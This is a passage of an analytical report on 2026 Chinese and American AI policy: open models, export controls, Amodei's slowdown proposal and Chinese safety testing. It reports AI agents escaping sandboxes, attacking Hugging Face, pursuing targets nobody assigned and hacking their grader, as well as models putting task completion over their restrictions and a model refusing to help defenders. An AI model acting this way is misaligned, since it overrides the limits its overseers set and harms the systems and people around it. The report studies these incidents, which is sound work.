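Three days before the speech, *People's Daily* published a commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026). The byline sounds like "world commentary" in Chinese and is evidently a pen name, so the piece probably reflects the paper's own position more closely than a guest column would. It contrasts "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to own and fence off, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good that should reach everyone.

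The commentary starts from the unequal distribution of computing power, data and talent. Africa, for example, has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. The commentary argues that this gap will become a lasting divide between rich and poor countries if governments do nothing, and that countries add to this danger by withholding AI and help to reduce it by sharing AI. Xi made the same point when he warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

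On this view, giving away models and training foreign engineers are part of governing AI well, just as safety tests are, and American export controls are a failure of governance. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but his words fit the American limits on chips. In November 2026 the United States extended those limits by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and by capping the computing power that Chinese companies could rent. Such rentals had supplied about two-fifths of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

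The best argument for the Chinese view is that AI's effects cross borders, so people who have no part in building it still bear its risks. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), a Fudan University scholar writing in *Beijing Review*, concluded that a small group should not dictate the rules. Many governments share China's priorities. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues reported that governments gave priority to building their countries' AI abilities, while most non-government groups ranked safety first.

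But wider access reduces only the harm of being left out. It doesn't make a model honest or easy to switch off, and it gives more people the chance to misuse one. The commentary itself cites a UN scientific panel's warning that rapid, large-scale deployment without controls carries enormous risks. Sharing AI would address those risks only if the receiving countries also got the means to test it and respond to accidents.

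China also applies national security very broadly at home. Chen Yixin's list of AI security risks, published in the regulator's magazine two months after the speech, began with political rumours. A government that regards rumours as a threat to the state is in a weak position to accuse others of applying national security too broadly, though this does not show that the American controls are justified.

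### The Action Plan and the new organisation

A year earlier, on 26 July 2025, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Shanghai conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan (translated by Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan appeared two days after the White House's AI plan, which stressed American leadership in setting standards. The Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main channel for governance.

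Most of its 13 points concern development, in areas such as industry, data, energy and digital infrastructure. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, testing systems, shared information about threats, and research to make models easier to understand. The twelfth calls on leading countries to help poorer ones with laboratories, training and data, and to recognise one another's safety-testing platforms.

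The plan supports open-source communities with clear safety standards, but it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technical resources. It does not specify who decides what is sensitive, which left room for the export controls that China proposed 15 months later.

In the autumn of 2025, details of the proposed organisation were still sparse, according to AI Safety in China. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the reported founders, and note that no major Western democracy joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

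The organisation's agenda is mainly training, infrastructure and access to technology. Xi's own pledges were of the same kind:

- 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years;
- centres for applying AI, developed with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. The programme would not let the organisation inspect a model or stop its release.

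A separate body in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with China's support for the United Nations as the main channel. Graylin described two interpretations. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees anything binding. In the second, the organisation complements a fund that Guterres has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thought the first described China's intent and the second described the organisation's actual work. The first interpretation would become more convincing if the organisation began writing technical standards for its members.

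Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another of the specialists in DigiChina, thought the offer would attract countries that cannot afford the best American models, but she wanted a broader range of members before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubted that Beijing would put cultural diversity ahead of its political preferences. She found it hard to imagine China supporting the language model that Taiwan is building with its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

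### What open models offer

On the day of the signing, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

*The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) argues that researchers anywhere can download an open model's weights and check it against a standard without having to trust its developer. This is especially useful between rivals, who will not let each other into their laboratories. But the inspection usually begins after the release, when the developer can no longer respond to a bad result by withholding the model.

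Open models can also help defenders. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes how some Chinese commentators contrasted dangerous American AI with helpful Chinese AI. The case is good evidence that strict refusals can hinder defenders, but a model that carries out their requests may also help attackers.

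The argument from access has the most evidence. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March, had some government funding and turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives these examples and points out that China benefits too, since its models can spread abroad without an export licence and give it influence there. In Trivium China's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer discusses the finding that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from Chinese ones. She sees a chance for Beijing to make the world depend on Chinese technology.

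Access also depends on the company. At the end of July, Shanghai-based MiniMax launched a video model and a few days later published its weights under a licence that barred people in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from using them without the company's approval. AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* reports that the company cited uncertain regulation, while its head of developer relations pointed to lawsuits by Hollywood studios. People in those places could still use the model as an online service. The case has little to do with safety or the Chinese government, but it shows that a company can promise openness to the world and still restrict who benefits.

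### What a developer cannot take back

However, people can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that copies would remain online even if the company took the weights down.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). If that gap holds, a capability that an American company restricts in April could appear in a freely downloadable model between August and November. Defenders would have until then to fix their systems. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, for which there may be no equivalent of a software patch.

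Chinese regulators could have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, infers that officials did not see these releases as an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, but officials who had never tested the models for severe dangers would also have allowed them.

Official statements since July have also differed. Xi attached no explicit condition to his support for open source, the planning ministry linked it to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think Beijing is moving towards three tiers, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in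 China. They say a general ban is unlikely because open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for.

Companies also have commercial reasons to close their models. Moonshot technicians said in May that their research team favoured open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. In July, laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their weights, although Reuters and the Financial Times were reporting talks about limiting foreign access. Graylin suggested that the leaders might not know of the plans, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed models.

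### The export controls of October 2026

The draft that followed supports the last of these explanations. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* summarises the AI items, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the exceptions.

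| Treatment in the draft | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself; models trained on "core" state data; advanced agents for military or other highly sensitive systems |
| Licence | Frontier models; models trained on "important data"; tools that find software flaws; leading agents; AI chip designs; large computing clusters |
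| Automatic licence | Open-source development; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; some joint research |
| No control | Technology already in the public domain |

The licence rule covers a frontier model's weights, source code and design if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or training efficiency. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the training condition, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the required operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the parameter condition.

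The two numerical limits give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network at a time. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses only about 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained it on, say, 35 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 5 × 10²⁶, five times the limit on operations. The parameter limit therefore affects Chinese companies much sooner, though ChinaTalk points out that they could avoid it by building slightly smaller models.

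Neither number measures danger, since a small model trained for hacking could fall below both. The proposed ban deals with danger more directly because it covers abilities such as self-replication, which Zhou Bowen's laboratory tests for. Officials would need reliable tests of their own to identify models with the banned abilities.

The Commerce Ministry said that criminals and other non-state groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would keep AI under human control. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* sees the controls more as a source of leverage. It argues that advanced chip packaging and software for combining different makers' chips are commercially valuable but carry no misuse risk. The argument is persuasive for those items. The article also treats the exception for AI sold as an online service as a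 way to keep foreigners dependent on Chinese providers, but the exception makes sense for safety too, because a provider can monitor a service and cut off an attacker.

The rules for open models are mild. An automatic licence lets a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it, so a developer could publish a three-trillion-parameter model this way unless the model fell under the ban. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules take effect. Concordia AI asked in a headline on 30 September whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. On 29 October, it described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

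Officials could still make the licences harder to get. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) advised companies not to treat the promised exceptions as final. On 17 November the new list was still a draft, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including when they license a model's weights for use abroad. The government will therefore learn more about where Chinese AI goes, even if it doesn't block any exports.

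Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open releases. Based on its handling of Covid-19, she expects that it would cut off other countries' access to new Chinese models and withhold details of the incident. Those countries would then lack the information they needed to protect themselves from the older models still in circulation.

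## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and China's response

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a plan to slow AI development worldwide. As part of the plan, he asked Washington to tighten its export controls on China. Chinese newspapers and ministries replied within three days, mostly to the part about China. Beijing proposed controls on exports of Chinese AI a month after the essay appeared.

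### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

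By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show how training goes wrong, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

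The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
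3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, for two reasons quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). Projects tied to the Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects escaped the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, American companies should slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

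Amodei wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model.

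In Amodei's reasoning, a lead over China makes a slowdown possible, although *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, says he never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and China continues at full speed, they can spend at most six months on extra safety work before China catches up. An 18-month lead would give them up to 18 months. Judging by the British estimate of how far open models trail in hacking ability, the actual lead may be closer to six months. Amodei wanted a year or two, so he needed either a longer lead or China's agreement, and he asked for both.

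That calculation assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's. If Chinese companies copy American models as much as Amodei believes, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and the lead would shrink more slowly.

### Support and opposition in the United States

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. The supporters differed on what companies should do. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withheld new capabilities could still use its unreleased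 models to build stronger ones, which is the process that alarmed Amodei.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had come out against a slowdown two days before the essay. President Trump rejected the idea on the Sunday, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). On Monday he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His government does accept some restraints, however, since in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh recalls.

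### Four Chinese replies in three days

*Global Times* replied on Sunday 13 September, the day *China Cyberspace* posted Chen Yixin's article on AI and political security. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to CNA, the editorial said the real aims were to curb China through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, preserve Washington's dominance, and keep China out of global AI governance. It also argued that shutting China out of innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

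*China Daily* followed on Monday with an editorial that described the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The paper also called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China.

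The same day, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and help no one, and called for open and inclusive development.

On Tuesday Guo answered questions about the wider warnings from American researchers. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This time Guo said that because AI was developing at "incredible speed", it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep it under control. He wanted the United Nations to have the main role. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he said, according to ETV Bharat.

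The difference in tone probably reflects the questions. On Monday Guo was responding to an American who wanted to hold China back, and on Tuesday to people worried about the technology. Read alone, the first answer makes the ministry seem more dismissive of the danger than it was. But Guo did not suggest in either answer that anyone should develop AI more slowly.

In a related dispute the week before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Distillation is common, and nobody objects when a developer uses its own large model to train a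 smaller one. The American complaint is about distilling a model without its owner's permission, and the ministry's point that many companies use the method does not answer it.

Chinese criticism continued through the week. On 17 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted a *Global Times* report under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'*.

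### Whether the plan serves American dominance

Amodei's own words support a good part of *Global Times*' charge of containment. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that widening the lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. China would then be negotiating from a weaker position than it has now.

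Amodei's safety argument could still be sincere, because someone who feared both runaway AI and Chinese military power would propose roughly what he did. Both of his reasons for slowing down concern what American companies were doing, and he wrote that Anthropic had also had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe. Only Anthropic's own commitment took effect immediately.

*Global Times* attributed the plan to Washington's wish for dominance, although President Trump had rejected it because he thought it would help China. Trump focused on the slowdown, which would let China catch up if adopted without the export controls. The newspaper focused on those controls, which would hold China back if adopted alone. The plan's effect on the balance between the two countries therefore depends on which parts governments adopt. The controls need only American action, while a slowdown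 needs rival companies to agree and probably a change in the law, so Beijing could reasonably expect the controls without the slowdown.

*China Daily*'s charge of profit-seeking also has some basis. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing, which The New Indian Express expected to value the company at more than two trillion dollars. The column cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Limits on progress could protect the leading companies, though they would also delay those companies' next products. Amodei's financial interest is a reason to examine the details of his plan, but it does not affect whether the agents did what he described.

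Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, also criticises the pursuit of the lead. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard asks what the lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots and factories. He also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he suggests that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to general AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

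### Whether it excludes China

*China Daily*'s comparison with a club fits the second step, which is open only to companies in democratic countries. A Chinese developer could accept every safety standard and still not qualify. It does not fit the third step, since Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". He set out four levels of possible agreement, each harder to reach than the last:

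- a ban on AI help with biological weapons;
- testing of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks;
- an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
- a full pause, which he thought unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

The first two levels resemble what Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists had asked for in London in April. The editorials therefore overstated the exclusion, although Amodei gave them some reason to. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in his essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

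That imbalance partly supports the *Global Times* argument that exclusion makes AI more dangerous. Chinese developers who don't learn how American agents escaped are more likely to repeat the mistake. CNA reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, so Chinese models can fail in similar ways. But the newspaper treated exclusion from safety research and from the chip market as the same thing. Developers can share information about accidents without sharing chips, and only exclusion from safety research clearly increases the risk of an accident.

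### Cooperation and how to verify it

Amodei and Guo both said that no country can make AI safe alone. Guo wanted a framework under the United Nations that shares AI's benefits, while Amodei wanted limits on what developers may do and evidence that they were keeping to them. China's position does not yet include a way to check what happens inside a laboratory, and CNA notes that China has not proposed independent monitors there.

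Amodei's speed limit has a similar gap. He modelled it on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column prefers the model of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they could not. On that principle, an early agreement on AI would cover released models, which both sides can test, and leave training for later, so it would not cover the process that worried Amodei most.

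The column also describes a mathematical model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how certain the players are that there is a prize. Four situations can result. In "Safe Harmony" both players pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each would rather pause but fears that the other won't. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the player behind races to overtake it.

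Amodei's plan assumes the last of these and relies on export controls to prevent the sprint. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. This suggests that evidence about accidents may do more than export controls to make China want a pause. Controls could still matter in practice, because computing power limits how fast a country can sprint. In the model, statements like "whoever wins AI, wins" also look harmful, because the more each side expects to gain from winning, the fewer agreements are worth accepting.

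### Why Beijing is unlikely to slow down

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that China currently sees an AI catastrophe as close. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he writes that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement but, with less computing power and slower progress, believe its takeoff is still far away. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. They worry most about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that foster dependence, or a mass movement that threatens the Party. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap with American ones.

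Chan's account of priorities fits China's binding rules, which deal mainly with content and consumer products. His point about a distant take-off is less certain. Two days after Amodei's essay, TC260 warned in version 3.0 of its framework that AI already showed signs of accelerating its own progress. Some Chinese engineers see this in their own work. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who compared an AI monopoly to a Nazi atomic bomb. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to match him within six months to a year, which would mean AI could do part of the work of building AI.

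Liu wrote that he has "no choice" but to join the arms race. If he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career in the same way, so he does not conclude that developers should slow down. For much the same reason, Amodei would not let American companies slow by more than their lead. Both men regret the race and think stopping alone would achieve nothing. Liu's post suggests that better evidence of danger may not change Chinese behaviour without some assurance that the Americans will stop too.

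China also has reason to refuse the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should therefore be ready to trade "the threat of throttling" for a deal in which both countries pace themselves. His objection applies to Amodei's rule that America slow by no more than its lead, because the rule never requires the United States to let China catch up. But a threat to throttle China would seem to confirm what *Global Times* says about American motives.

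Mistrust is another obstacle. Chan writes that China and the United States each fear the other will use AI to improve its cyberweapons and military. A Chinese official who agreed with slowing down would still have to worry that American laboratories were continuing in secret, and American officials have the same worry about China.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The 2025 version of China's framework made preventing loss of control a principle, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle concerned dangers to human survival. Chan points out that neither country wants terrorists to make viruses with AI, or autonomous systems to hack its companies by accident. He would start with each government acknowledging how the other sees the risks,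 and leave a global slowdown or an arms-control treaty for later.

### The Washington summit and after

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in 2024. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington on 24 September 2026, and several American groups wanted them to go further. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two sides should find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. On the day of the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged both presidents in *Trump-Xi Summit* to start addressing AI and biological weapons.

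Washington had to weigh AI against other issues in its relations with China. Under a truce from the previous year, China supplied the rare earths that American missiles and drones need, in return for lower tariffs. Chan told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because Beijing could restrict rare earths again, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Trump's officials had held off sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation. These pressures made it harder for Washington to adopt Amodei's controls in full, although it tightened its chip rules in November.

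Neither president agreed to slow AI development, but their meeting produced talk of a new dialogue on AI, due to begin in November. A few days after the summit, Andrew Polk of Trivium China said it was unclear exactly what that meant. His colleague Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, the dialogue is more likely to succeed on accidents and terrorism than on the pace of development.

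Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which mainly proposed principles for legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Part 2 rarely mentions international coordination and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen and Xue Lan still argued against a slowdown.

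Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, thinks the American lead is far too short for Amodei's approach. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require China's agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. A pause would address the Chinese complaint that Americans ask for restraint while protecting their own lead, but it would also use up some of that lead before China had promised anything. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

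## What Chinese AI developers do about safety

Slowing AI development would require government action, but companies already choose how thoroughly to test each model, whether to hold it back and what to tell the public about its faults. Chinese law regulates chatbots' output much more closely than their capabilities. Developers therefore make these choices fairly freely, so their conduct is better evidence of their priorities than the statements they sign.

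### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI compares Chinese and foreign models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers 15 developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent in China and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area. The capability tests include CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles that Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses. The safety tests measure, for example, how often a model refuses harmful requests. Concordia also publishes a risk index, on which capable models with weak safeguards do worst.

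Concordia places a model on the "risk frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, model B scores 70 and 50, and model C 65 and 65. A and B are on the frontier. C is not, because A is more capable and less safe. In the first report, on the third quarter of 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models. They were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

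*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of that report, says that over the previous year the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. This measure follows the riskiest model released so far, so it can never fall, and a typical model may have changed much less. A 50% rise in the index doesn't mean that a disaster became 50% more likely.

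Risk indices varied more by company than by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in all four areas. The indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, as did xAI's Grok in loss of control.

Safeguards were weak across the industry. Only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts in one biology test, and only 15% did so in another. When Concordia tried 31 ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On a test of honesty, four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or what it has done.

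In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. Developers can write thousands of dangerous questions and reward the model for declining to answer them, but they can't as easily list every situation in which an agent might hide a mistake or exceed its instructions.

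On 12 August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had passed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the rise. Some of the rise is probably real, because the summer's new models were much better at hacking.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, found a similar split in AI agents. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, agents that run on personal devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In the second quarter CAICT tested OpenClaw-type agents. Their content was generally under control apart from some hallucinations, but they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations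 by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

Developers have evidently learned to pass the content tests that the regulator requires. No comparable requirement has yet forced them to make agents refuse harmful tasks. CAICT's published tests had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models, so developers had little outside pressure to do so until 2026.

Unlike CAICT, Fangcun AI named the model it assessed, DeepSeek 4.1. According to Global Times, Fangcun found the model much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close or equal to leading closed models in several areas. It also found the cases already mentioned in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said these problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. That is probably true, though Fangcun hopes to work for such developers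 and so has a reason to soften its criticism.

Alibaba has tested its Qwen3.8 against Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba competes with Z.AI, but the result is more credible because it also reported its own model's attempts.

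NDTV's *Explained* reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* instead names the American company Frontier Security as the tester.

### Chinese and Western companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, assigned the grades. Overall scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows each company's overall score and its grades in three of the six areas.

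| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

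All three Chinese companies scored far below the three leaders, but xAI and France's Mistral scored no better. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents. Z.AI and Alibaba got higher grades there than Meta. The reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and credited it with properly handling an agent that had acted without permission.

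The three Chinese companies did worst where the reviewers wanted documents, such as a plan for testing dangerous capabilities, and none had published a safety framework. The reviewers said that Z.AI's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving protection against extreme risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. This particularly affects its grades for Chinese companies, which may tell their regulator things they don't publish. To reduce the problem, the Institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules and sent every company a questionnaire. Z.AI and four American companies answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

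Two of the 37 indicators also reflect the Institute's own outlook. One rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, and the other for answering the questionnaire. Two indicators can't account for the gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic. A more serious problem than bias is that the index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the most interesting changes in Chinese practice.

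### GLM-5.3: two weeks' delay

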